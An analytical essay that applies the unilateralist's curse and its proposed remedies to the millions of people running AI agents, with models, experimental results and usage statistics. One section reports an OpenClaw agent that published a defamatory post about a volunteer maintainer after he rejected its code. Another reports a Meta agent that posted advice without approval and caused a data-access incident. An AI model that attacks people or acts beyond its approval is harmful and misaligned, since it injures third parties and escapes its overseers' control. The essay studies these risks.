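# Why remedies for the unilateralist's curse assume few, identifiable actors

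## The unilateralist's curse and its proposed remedies

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act alone, even if no member is selfish or careless. If ten people know the same secret, it comes out as soon as one of them thinks it should, even if the other nine disagree. The person who most favours disclosure therefore decides for the group, and that person is more likely than a typical member to overestimate its value.

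*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account. It defines a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whether or not the others cooperate. In one example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately, and nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree.

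In one real case, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did. He released a dozen or two from England, and rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. In another case, in the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure would. Bostrom and his co-authors call the introduction of rabbits a clear mistake but leave open whether the magazine was right to publish.

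The curse also runs in reverse. When an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group acts too little. A veto in the United Nations Security Council can have this effect. The mathematics is the same with the sign changed, so most of what follows deals only with the case of too much action.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that members of a group facing the unilateralist's curse confer, discount their own judgement, or leave the decision to someone else. Most of their examples feature a modest number of well-placed parties, such as a team of scientists or a set of governments. Millions of mostly anonymous people now run AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to take actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands or sending messages. Whether the remedies would work for them depends on what each remedy requires of the group.

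### The model

Suppose each member of a group of N wants an initiative to go ahead if and only if its true value to the common good, V\*, is positive. Nobody knows V\*, but each member has an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error that is independent of the other members' errors. Every member is also a naive actor, someone who acts whenever the initiative looks good to them and ignores what others think.

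Now let V\* be negative, so that the right outcome is for nobody to act. A member goes wrong if his or her error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The probability that a given member goes wrong is then p = 1 − F(−V\*). The whole group holds back only if every member does, which has probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one member acts is

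P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V\* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A member acts wrongly only if their error exceeds +1, so p is about 0.16. The probability that all five members of a group hold back is 0.84^5, or about 0.42, so P is about 0.58. A harmful initiative that a lone decider would launch about one time in six therefore goes ahead more often than not in a group of five. Bostrom and colleagues say that the chance passes one half with four members, but with four it is 49.9 per cent, and it passes one half only with five. With twenty members, the number of nations in the climate example, P is about 0.97.

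The group almost never makes the opposite mistake. If V\* were +1, it would miss the opportunity only if all five members were too pessimistic to act, which has a probability of about one in ten thousand. This asymmetry is the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even though each member's estimate is unbiased. It depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If all five members made exactly the same error, P would fall back to 0.16.

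The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in economics. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins it, and so tends to overpay. The motives differ, since a bidder wants a bargain and the members of the group in the model want what is best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues also contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which implies that the average judgement of a large and reasonably competent group tends towards the truth. In a unilateralist situation the highest judgement decides the outcome, and that judgement drifts further from the truth as the group grows.

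The formula describes only naive actors. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this point against loose popular versions of the idea, while accepting the original result as correct. It argues that an actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others follow their own judgement and none of them acts, they all think the initiative is bad. They are as sensible as the actor, so the actor has probably missed something. A group in which everyone follows their own impression is therefore not in equilibrium, because a member who reasoned this way would want to deviate.

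The evidence suggests that real people mostly do not reason this way. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments, some with elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers, in which everyone had the same goal but different information. Participants often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more, and on the whole they acted too often. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad result, and this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Group size may therefore matter for psychological as well as arithmetical reasons.

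### The principle of conformity and the remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general remedy called the principle of conformity. Under this principle, a person in a unilateralist situation who is acting out of concern for the common good should act alone less readily, to the degree that would be expected in advance to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, were everyone in unilateralist situations to follow it, it would be expected to remove any surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise produce. The principle does not forbid acting alone, and it does not specify how to meet this standard. Bostrom and colleagues describe three models for doing so.

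Under collective deliberation, members share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If they disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, pooling the evidence should bring their estimates together, and the group can then act on its best joint estimate.

Under epistemic deference, which Bostrom and colleagues also call the meta-rationality model, members change their beliefs about the initiative because others judge, or probably judge, differently. They can do this without communicating. A member assumes that their own estimate is the highest in the group and that everyone else would hold back, then estimates the initiative's value on that assumption. In practice this raises the member's action threshold, which is how good an initiative must look before they act on it. Careful bidders do something similar at auctions when they bid below their own estimate of an item's worth.

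Under moral deference, a member may still think the initiative is good but leaves the decision to the group, a rule or an institution. The authors' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest illustration is a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide, using his or her own judgement. This would remove the curse because the decision would no longer fall to whoever happened to be most optimistic, but the authors do not expect anyone to adopt the rule.

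Several norms in the same family are more realistic. Members can defer to existing institutions, such as laws, customs or professional conventions, where general deference to them would lift the curse. They can press for a majority vote among those able to act and abide by the result. Where no vote is possible, each can imagine one and act only if they judge that a majority would be in favour. Members can also agree to stop until they have settled on a procedure. American microbiologists did this in mid-1974, when they accepted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research (the joining of genetic material from different sources), which held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm in practice to be a composite that depends on which laws already exist and how easily the members can communicate.

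### Few, identifiable, like-minded

A remedy might assume that the group's members are few, identifiable or like-minded. Members are identifiable if the other members or an authority can name, count and contact them. They are like-minded if they judge by the same standard of value and differ only in their estimates. The climate example meets all three conditions, since twenty nations are few, anyone can list them, and by stipulation all of them care about the common good. Other cases, including several from the literature on the curse itself, meet some of the conditions but not others.

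A group of actors can be small and still include people nobody has identified. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, and saw that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. There cannot have been many of them, since the work took rare skill and equipment, but Rotblat inferred that they existed without knowing who they were. He first vowed to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. In the hydrogen bomb case, the four governments knew of one another, but no list of those who held the secret would have included the staff of a magazine until they had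 worked it out for themselves.

The Security Council's five permanent members are few and identifiable but not like-minded. Bostrom and colleagues grant that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest differences about the common good. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart because governments tend to defend both in the same terms. The United States, for example, justified its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that the resolution would impede peace talks. The distinction matters for the remedies because sharing evidence can settle differences in estimates, but there is no reason to expect it to settle differences in aims.

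Large groups can be identifiable. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, extends the climate example to many more actors. He suggests that most cities could afford to release the aerosols, and that one of them almost certainly would if each decided separately. Yet he thinks it very unlikely that a single city would go ahead over the objections of the rest of the world, because international negotiation and its institutions already stand in the way. There are thousands of cities, but each has a known location, officials who can be contacted and a national government above it. On this account, cities are manageable because institutions can reach them, and their number matters much less.

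Like-minded actors could in principle settle on the same strategy even if they were numerous and had no contact. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a short mathematical addendum to the work on the curse, assumes a group of any size whose members have identical preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. He proves that if they all follow the best strategy they could share, no member can improve the result by departing from it alone. Each member could work out that strategy independently, provided that they knew what kind of situation they were in and roughly how many others were in it.

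Identifying actors can mean naming, counting or contacting them. These usually go together, but someone can estimate that a tool has forty thousand users without being able to name or write to any of them. Members of a group must be able to contact one another to deliberate, whereas a member who just wants to set a sensible action threshold may only need to know roughly how many members there are.

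### What the authors concede

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that most of their methods depend on members recognising that they are in a unilateralist situation. Obeying a law is presumably an exception, since a person can comply without having heard of the curse. Recognising the situation does not require being able to identify the other parties, which they say is "necessary for some but not all of our proposed solutions".

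The remedies in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" differ in how much communication and coordination they need. Deliberation may be impractical because communication is costly and participants may be unable to identify one another. It may even be self-defeating when the disputed initiative is the release of the information that members would need to share. Deference to institutions and actual voting will lift the curse only where extensive communication and coordination are possible. An imagined vote or a higher threshold for acting can work without either.

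The methods that require no communication also have drawbacks. According to the authors, discounting one's own estimate typically requires knowing or estimating the number of other agents. It also takes more calculation than people can usually manage, and the value of a real initiative can seldom be expressed as a single comparable number, so they judge the full version typically infeasible. The imagined vote depends on guessing correctly what others think, though they expect it to help somewhat even when the guesses are poor.

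The paper is more hopeful when it discusses who should vote. It considers including everyone the initiative would affect, and excluding a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result. Both ideas have some merit, and the paper leaves the question open. But it notes that if all and only those able to act can vote, the voters would "in many cases, be relatively easy to identify". That is surely true of twenty nations with an aerosol programme, but doubtful for physicists in 1939. The remark is consistent with the earlier warning about participants who cannot identify one another, because it covers only "many cases", but it suggests that the paper was written mainly with cases like the twenty nations in mind.

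Even with a known group, the result of a vote can depend on who is counted. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted against the leak, while the public might well have voted for it. Partly because of cases like this, Bostrom and colleagues claim only a *prima facie* case for the principle of conformity. They consider it decisive where the curse's bias towards action is stronger than any bias a society already has against acting alone.

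Some of these concessions were added in the 2016 article. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version published as a working paper by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lacks the passage on recognising the situation and identifying the other parties, though it ends with the same observation that to resist the curse one must first become aware of being in it. Its main text also lacks the sentence on knowing or estimating the number of agents, though two endnotes touch on the point. The 1974 moratorium, Rotblat and the Security Council vetoes were also added in 2016. The comment that the capable group would often be easy to identify is in both versions, so it predates the caveats that now accompany it.

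In 2013, after outlining the three models, Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people might work at a more general level, by promoting institutions that make unilateralist situations less likely to arise. The revision also dropped this suggestion, and the article has the passage about identifying the other parties in its place. The older suggestion requires nothing of the individual members, who need not know one another or even know that the curse exists.

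## From five deciders to millions of software users

Five naive actors launch an initiative of value −1 slightly more often than not, and a larger group launches worse ones. V\*, the value at which a group is as likely to act as to hold back, measures how much worse. At V\*, the chance that every member holds back is one half, so (1 − p)^N = 0.5, where N is the number of members and p is the chance that any one of them mistakenly acts. This p is about 13 per cent for five people and about one in 1.4 million for a million people. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, each p corresponds to one value of V\*.

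| Naive actors | Value of V\* at which action is as likely as not | Chance that an initiative of value −3 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.13 | 0.7 per cent |
| 20 | −1.82 | 2.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | −3.20 | 74 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | −4.83 | practically 100 per cent |

An initiative of value −3 is harmful by three times the typical error one person makes in judging its value. A lone decider would launch it about once in 740 tries. Among a million independent naive actors, about 1,350 would launch it.

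The even-odds value falls slowly once the group is large. Growing the group 200-fold, from five people to 1,000, lowers the value by about 2.1, while growing it another 1,000-fold, to a million, lowers it by only 1.6. A rough headcount is therefore good enough for most purposes, and only rough headcounts exist for people who run AI agents.

Two assumptions matter more than the headcount. The first is that N counts only people who could take the initiative and who actually consider it. If one user in a thousand ever thinks of a particular scheme, a million users amount to 1,000 deciders. The second is that errors follow a normal curve, which is least reliable at its extremes, where the most optimistic member of a large group is found. A double-exponential distribution with the same standard deviation produces very large errors more often. Under that distribution, the even-odds value hardly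 changes for five people, at −0.96, but drops to about −9.5 for a million. If very large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts, the table understates the problem for large groups and is about right for small ones.

### When almost everyone holds back

The table treats all million people as naive, though most are not. Many would hold back out of habit or because of a law, and some might raise their action threshold to allow for the others. But the danger a group poses depends on the number of naive actors in it, not on their share of the group.

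If an initiative has a value of −1 and four people in a group of a million are naive, the chance that at least one of the four acts is 49.9 per cent. With fourteen naive people, it is 91 per cent. If the other 999,986 people act only when the initiative looks better than +5, the chance that any of them acts is about one in 1,000. Their action changes the outcome only in the 9 per cent of cases in which none of the fourteen acts, so they add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk.

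The number of naive people needed for an even chance that someone goes ahead rises steeply as the initiative gets worse. It takes four at a value of −1, about 30 at −2, about 510 at −3 and about 22,000 at −4. Restraint by the majority therefore does help. If a campaign persuaded 999 people in every 1,000 to leave such decisions alone, a share few public campaigns have ever reached, the million would behave like a group of 1,000, and the even-odds value would improve from −4.83 to −3.20. Very harmful initiatives would go ahead much less often, but moderately harmful ones would go ahead almost as surely as before.

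When a remedy relies on each person's restraint, persuading the same share of people leaves more of them unpersuaded as the group grows. In a group of five, persuading four members leaves one naive actor, who launches an initiative of value −1 about 16 per cent of the time. Persuading four-fifths of a million people leaves 200,000 naive actors. Lewis and colleagues observed an aversion to sole responsibility that reduced excess action, but they observed this in small groups, so it offers limited reassurance about large ones.

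### When people make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but real people's errors are correlated because people read the same news and many consult the same AI models. To allow for this, we can split each person's error into a shared part and an individual part, keeping the total variance at 1.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance in people's errors is shared. The shared error then has a standard deviation of about 0.95, and the personal error has one of about 0.32. Among a million people, the largest personal error is typically about 4.8 standard deviations, or roughly 1.5. An initiative of value −3 therefore goes ahead if the shared error exceeds the remaining 1.5, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, it would be practically certain to go ahead.

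The improvement is large, although the million deciders are still more than forty times as likely as a lone decider to make the mistake. The improvement also depends on very high overlap. If only half of the variance is shared, the chance rises back to a little over 70 per cent.

The drawback of shared errors is that they can mislead much of the crowd at once. When errors are independent, about 1,350 people in a million favour the initiative of value −3 every time. When 90 per cent of the variance is common, usually nobody favours it, but about eight times in 10,000 the shared error is so large that more than half a million people do. If a single act does all the damage, as when someone reveals a secret, the crowd with shared errors is much safer. If the damage grows with each person who acts, shared errors leave the average harm unchanged but concentrate it in rare episodes.

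How much agent users' errors overlap is an open question. Two people who run agents on the same model will probably get similar advice and see similar mistakes. They may still differ widely in how much they trust the model, which is a personal judgement.

### Installations, agents and people

Of the examples Bostrom and colleagues give, the press comes closest to a crowd. Journalists at many outlets may hold the same sensitive information, and it becomes public as soon as one outlet decides that the public interest outweighs the risk. News outlets have editors, lawyers and published addresses. Most people who now run AI agents have none of these, and no one knows how many such people there are.

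The best-known case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under an earlier name. It runs on a computer the user controls. According to the United Nations University (UNU), it runs continuously in the background, wakes at intervals, reads the user's files, browses the web, sends emails and executes commands. The user can connect it to models from different companies.

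OpenClaw attracted public attention in late January 2026, and within a few days it had 2 million visitors and "millions of installations", according to *Agents Unleashed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The number of installations can exceed the number of users, because one person can install the software on several machines or install it and never open it.

In July 2026 the project became a non-profit foundation, and its announcement on the OpenClaw website claimed "4.5 million new claws being born every week", where a claw is an agent. At that rate more than 230 million would appear in a year, so the figure can hardly be a count of people.

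AI agents can far outnumber the people who own them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found its database open to anyone, and their report, *Hacking Moltbook*, put the number of human owners at only 17,000, or 88 agents per person. Nothing limited how fast an account could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. The site also did not check that posts came from agents, so people could post while posing as one.

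A group of 17,000 independent naive actors, the lower Moltbook figure, has an even chance of launching an initiative of value −3.9. For 1.5 million, the higher figure, the value is −4.9. The size of the group therefore has little effect on the calculation, since an 88-fold error in it changes the value by one standard deviation.

The first step of the calculation should still count people, because the owner of 88 agents makes one judgement about how much freedom to give them. After that, each agent may have its own opportunities to do harm. If the agents share a model and instructions, they will make similar mistakes, as in the case where errors are mostly common.

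The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published some of the few available user figures. It released its open-source agent software, DeepSeek Harness, on 13 August 2026. By early November it claimed 1.54 million daily active users, up from about 271,000 in late September, the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *DeepSeek* (2026). The September figure counts only users who connected to DeepSeek's own servers, so it excludes anyone who ran the software another way. These are the company's own numbers, and a user account is not always a separate person, but they measure daily use rather than downloads.

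At least one agent product has more than a million daily users, according to its maker, and OpenClaw may well have more. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* lists Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and Snowflake among the companies that released or announced rival products in the months after OpenClaw took off. Some people use several of these products, so adding up each one's users would overstate the total.

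### How much freedom the agents have

A person who runs an agent chooses an autonomy setting, which determines what the agent may do without asking first. The fullest evidence on these choices comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its agent for writing software, and from the programming interface through which other businesses use its models.

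Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the experienced users are heavy users who ran hundreds of sessions in a few months. Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual growth of trust, but says some users may be setting the product to match a preference they already had.

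Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is sensible for software development, where tests catch many errors and the programmer can restore an earlier version. It is a weaker safeguard for actions that are complete as soon as the agent takes them, such as publishing a post or emailing a stranger.

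The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median hardly changed from about 45 seconds. The longest turns come from the most ambitious uses.

The second source covers more kinds of work. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. It estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73 per cent involved a human in some way, and that 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls. Manual checks showed that it sometimes misclassified calls as involving a human, so the 73 per cent figure is an upper bound.

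These averages are reassuring for most purposes, but they are the wrong statistic for a unilateralist situation, where a single action can decide the outcome. Even 0.8 per cent of the sample is about 8,000 actions, though most of those were presumably harmless, such as a routine message to a customer. Human involvement was also lowest on the most complex tasks, at 67 per cent of calls, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

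Approval does not guarantee scrutiny either. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Someone who approves that often has probably stopped reading some of the requests. Anthropic has since offered an "auto mode" in Claude Code that replaces constant requests for approval. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote in August 2026 that he preferred it to asking people to approve every few steps, but noted that it would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of the cases at issue.

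No comparable figures exist for OpenClaw. The program has an optional report on each user's setup. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the report covers the messaging channels and model providers the user has configured, the installed plugins, and the number of sessions, but not permission settings. Axios described the software as having "minimal guardrails", and people who install an agent to run overnight are unlikely to want it to wait for approval. Claude Code's users, who mostly write software under a cautious default, are probably a poor guide to OpenClaw's.

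### Who can see the users

The ability to count, name or contact agent users is split among several organisations.

The OpenClaw project is the least able to identify its own users. By default, each copy checks daily for a newer version, sending its software version and the type of computer but nothing that identifies the installation or the person. The optional reports also lack a lasting identifier, so two reports may come from the same machine or from different ones. The project's developers state that these reports do not measure active users. OpenClaw's public telemetry page describes a separate count of installations, but users can opt out of it with one command.

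Yet the project can reach many of these people without knowing who they are. The server that answers the daily check can attach a short note, which the program shows to the user alongside the news of an update. The note reaches everyone who has left update checks on, though users can turn them off. Users cannot reply through this channel, and the project cannot tell who has read the note.

Some users can be identified in other ways. In an August 2026 article in The AI Corner, Steinberger said that more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a code change in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had written code now in the project. Nearly 30,000 had signed up for its events, according to the foundation. These users are probably the easiest for a moderator or conference organiser to contact, and are likely to be among the best informed. The counts leave out people who installed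 the agent and told nobody.

Outsiders can find badly configured copies. OpenClaw listens only to its own machine by default, but some people place it directly on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. These numbers measure carelessness about network settings. A scan reveals an internet address, often that of a rented server, but not who rents the server.

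The agents' work is just as hard to trace. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* is a page in an index of 44 AI agents. The index is meant to count the code each agent has contributed to public projects on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It lists no detectable signal of such contributions from OpenClaw.

Companies that sell access to models see much more. They have customer accounts and usually payment details, so in principle they could act as gatekeepers by contacting customers or cutting them off. But they still see only part of what happens. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it built the product, but when a customer's own agent calls its models through the programming interface, it cannot reliably link the separate requests into one session. It also could not determine whether some of the riskiest actions in its sample, including apparent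 data thefts, were real or tests. If an agent uses several providers, each sees only part of its activity. Nvidia's version of OpenClaw can run an openly available model on the user's own hardware, in which case no model provider sees anything.

Employers have the most direct control, at least over agents they know about. But Nick Durkin, chief technology officer of the software company Harness, told Axios that most companies were still working out who may act, what is allowed and how to track an agent's decisions. Harness sells tools for managing software, so he has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty.

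### Whose loss is it?

Bostrom and colleagues define the unilateralist's curse for initiatives with significant effects on other people, so it applies only where one user's choice can harm others. Much of what agents do wrong falls outside that definition, as two incidents from February 2026 illustrate.

In one of them, a researcher at Meta was running an agent that deleted her inbox by mistake. She had chosen to give it access to her email, and the loss was almost entirely hers. If a million people give agents the same access, some of them are practically certain to lose messages, as the formula for P predicts. But this is not a case of the curse, because no one else suffers from the most optimistic user's judgement. Each person can weigh the convenience against the risk and accept the result. A warning or a better default might help them, but they have no reason to consult or defer to one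 another.

The other incident harmed someone who had made no such choice. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI. The agent behind the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison 2026, *12th February 2026*). The post was about 1,100 words long and contained factual errors.

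Shambaugh reconstructed the events in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his website, The Shamblog. The person who ran the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had by then written to explain the setup. The agent was a copy of OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and its task was to find and fix errors in scientific software. The operator called this a social experiment and said they had supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, and responded to the complaints by telling the agent to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post.

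The agent's instructions did not include attacking anybody. They were in a file describing its personality, which called it a "scientific programming God" and included directions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. The operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had been added, and the agent could edit the file itself. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was.

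Whether this is a case of the unilateralist's curse depends on what the operator was trying to do. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He based the first figure partly on the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and on differences in style between its posts and the operator's. His evidence is circumstantial because the operator's account cannot be verified and the only available record of the agent's activity is what it did in public.

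If the most likely version is right, the case fits the unilateralist's curse reasonably well. The operator let an almost unsupervised agent loose on projects run by volunteers. Many thousands of people could have done the same, and one who thought well enough of the idea did. The operator meant to help scientific software, so the mistake was in estimating the risk. Under the second version, the operator wanted to hurt someone, or at least did not mind doing so, and advice about discounting one's own judgement does not apply.

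The fit is imperfect even under the first version. In the model, one act settles the matter for everybody, as when someone publishes a secret. Here the damage fell mostly on one man, and another operator could do the same to another maintainer the next day, so the harm grows with the number of people who misjudge it. The operator also never considered the blog post and judged it worthwhile. The only decision was the earlier one about how much freedom to allow, and nothing at that point would have shown that it was a choice on other people's behalf.

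The public does not know who the operator was. In findings published on The Shamblog about a week after the attack, Shambaugh still described the agent's owner as unknown. The operator then came forward without giving a name, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also refers to an anonymous person. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and demographic group but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt, and no later public report appears to have named anyone. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

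When a similar failure happens inside a company, someone can be held to account. In March 2026 Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its in-house agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. A colleague acted on the advice, causing a security incident that gave employees access to sensitive company and customer data. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. The company owned the agent and the forum and employed the people involved, so it could find out what had happened and change the rules for all of them.

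## Collective deliberation: sharing evidence before anyone acts

People who don't share an employer such as Meta can still confer before any of them acts. Bostrom and colleagues treat this remedy, collective deliberation, as a first line of defence against the curse.

When five naive actors face an initiative of value −1, at least one of them launches it 58 per cent of the time. If the five instead share their estimates and act only when the average is positive, they launch it only 1.3 per cent of the time, because the average of their independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Part of this gain comes from making one decision instead of five, which would cut the chance to 16 per cent, the same as for a lone actor, even if the joint estimate were no better than any single member's. The rest comes from averaging, which partly cancels out the independent errors.

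The gain depends on every member taking part. If four members pool their estimates and the fifth stays away and acts naively, the chance of a mistake is about 18 per cent, slightly higher than if one person had decided alone.

Bostrom and colleagues compared the expected results of several remedies for a group of five. Pooling all the information requires the most communication. Two methods that require none, raising the threshold for action and letting the tallest member decide, did nearly as well on average. Deliberation therefore has to take fairly little effort to be worth choosing over the alternatives.

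### What each step requires

Deliberation has four steps. The members find one another, exchange evidence, arrive at a common estimate, and hold back until they have done so.

Members can find one another only if they are identifiable, meaning that a message can reach them and they can answer it. They don't need to use their real names, since people can deliberate under pseudonyms. OpenClaw's update notes reach many users but don't allow replies, while a public forum where people can reply reaches only those who visit it.

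Exchanging evidence takes longer as a group grows. Twenty nations can each hear from the other nineteen in an afternoon. If a million people each spoke for one minute, hearing them all would take almost two years of continuous listening. A group this large needs some way to condense what its members know.

Sharing evidence can also cause the harm that the group is trying to avoid. Bostrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain. The scientists can safely debate publication among themselves, because they all know about the strain already, but they cannot consult outside experts without telling more people. Rotblat faced the same difficulty in 1939, since he could not have asked other physicists about keeping the chain reaction secret without revealing it to them. Someone who discovers a way to make AI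 agents attack strangers would face a similar problem when asking for advice on a public forum.

To reach a common estimate, members must at least agree on what they are estimating. If one member counts harm to wildlife and another does not, they can share every fact and still disagree. Members must also report honestly, and someone determined to act has a reason to exaggerate the benefits. Even these conditions may not be enough. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreement often persists after everyone has been thoroughly briefed and able to discuss the issue.

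Different values do not always make deliberation worse. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can keep collecting information or stop and vote. Committees with more diverse preferences deliberate for longer in this model and decide more accurately. But the committee acts only when enough members vote for an option. In a unilateralist situation, a member who tires of a long discussion can act alone.

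Holding back is the most demanding step because every member who can act must do it. Members can share evidence without agreeing to wait for the group's conclusion. The microbiologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had agreed on a pause separately, before the meeting.

### The cost of talking and of agreeing

Small groups with a shared goal do not always talk, even when talking would help. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, put 485 people into groups of five and asked each group to guess which of two boxes a computer had selected. One box held seven blue balls and three red, and the other held the reverse. Each member privately saw one ball drawn from the selected box, a clue that was right 70 per cent of the time. A correct group decision earned every member 100 points and a wrong one earned nothing, so all members had the same incentive.

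Before voting, members could ask to enter an online chat. The chat was free in some sessions and cost each member 20 or 60 points a minute in others. The voting rule also set how many requests were needed to open the chat. Under majority rule, three votes chose a box and three requests opened the chat. Under the veto rule, the group chose the red box only if all five voted for it, and the chat opened only if all five asked. Under the consensus rule, either box needed all five votes, but a single request opened the chat. The table gives the percentage of groups that talked.

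| Voting rule | Requests needed | Free | 20 points a minute | 60 points a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 of 5 | 100 | 48.5 | 52.8 |
| Veto | 5 of 5 | 90 | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| Consensus | 1 of 5 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Groups that talked nearly always shared their clues. The average conversation lasted about 16 seconds, so even at the higher price, talking cost each member far less than a correct answer was worth. The low figures for majority rule are less worrying than they look, since a majority vote already combines five equally good clues and the theory predicted that talk would add nothing. The veto groups stood to gain from talking, but most of them didn't talk when they had to pay for it.

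Groups talked more when one unidentified member had seen three balls instead of one. At the higher price, the share that talked rose from 7.1 to 21.5 per cent among veto groups and from 52.8 to 81.8 per cent among majority groups. People seem more willing to pay to talk when someone in the group may know more than they do.

The experiment made most of the process easy, since the software had already assembled each group, the members wanted the same thing, and the chat room was one click away. Many groups still didn't talk because several members had to want the conversation at the same time. The consensus groups avoided this problem because one willing member could bring in the other four, and nobody has a comparable power over the users of an AI agent.

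Reaching agreement has its own drawbacks. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, had 101 Oxford students divide money in groups of three, which started with £20, or seven, which started with £50. Members proposed divisions and voted on them, and the sum halved each time a proposal failed. Some groups needed a majority to pass a proposal and others needed everyone.

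Larger groups agreed less often under both majority rule and unanimity. Under majority rule, 88 per cent of first-round proposals passed in groups of three and 75 per cent in groups of seven, compared with 74 and 67 per cent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg had expected unanimity's disadvantage to be greater in large groups, but it was not.

One reason is that people in larger groups adapted to the unanimity rule by accepting more proposals. In groups of three, members accepted other people's proposals 84 per cent of the time. If members of the groups of seven had accepted proposals at the same rate and voted independently, all six people other than the proposer would have agreed only about 35 per cent of the time. Instead, they accepted 91 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of proposals passed.

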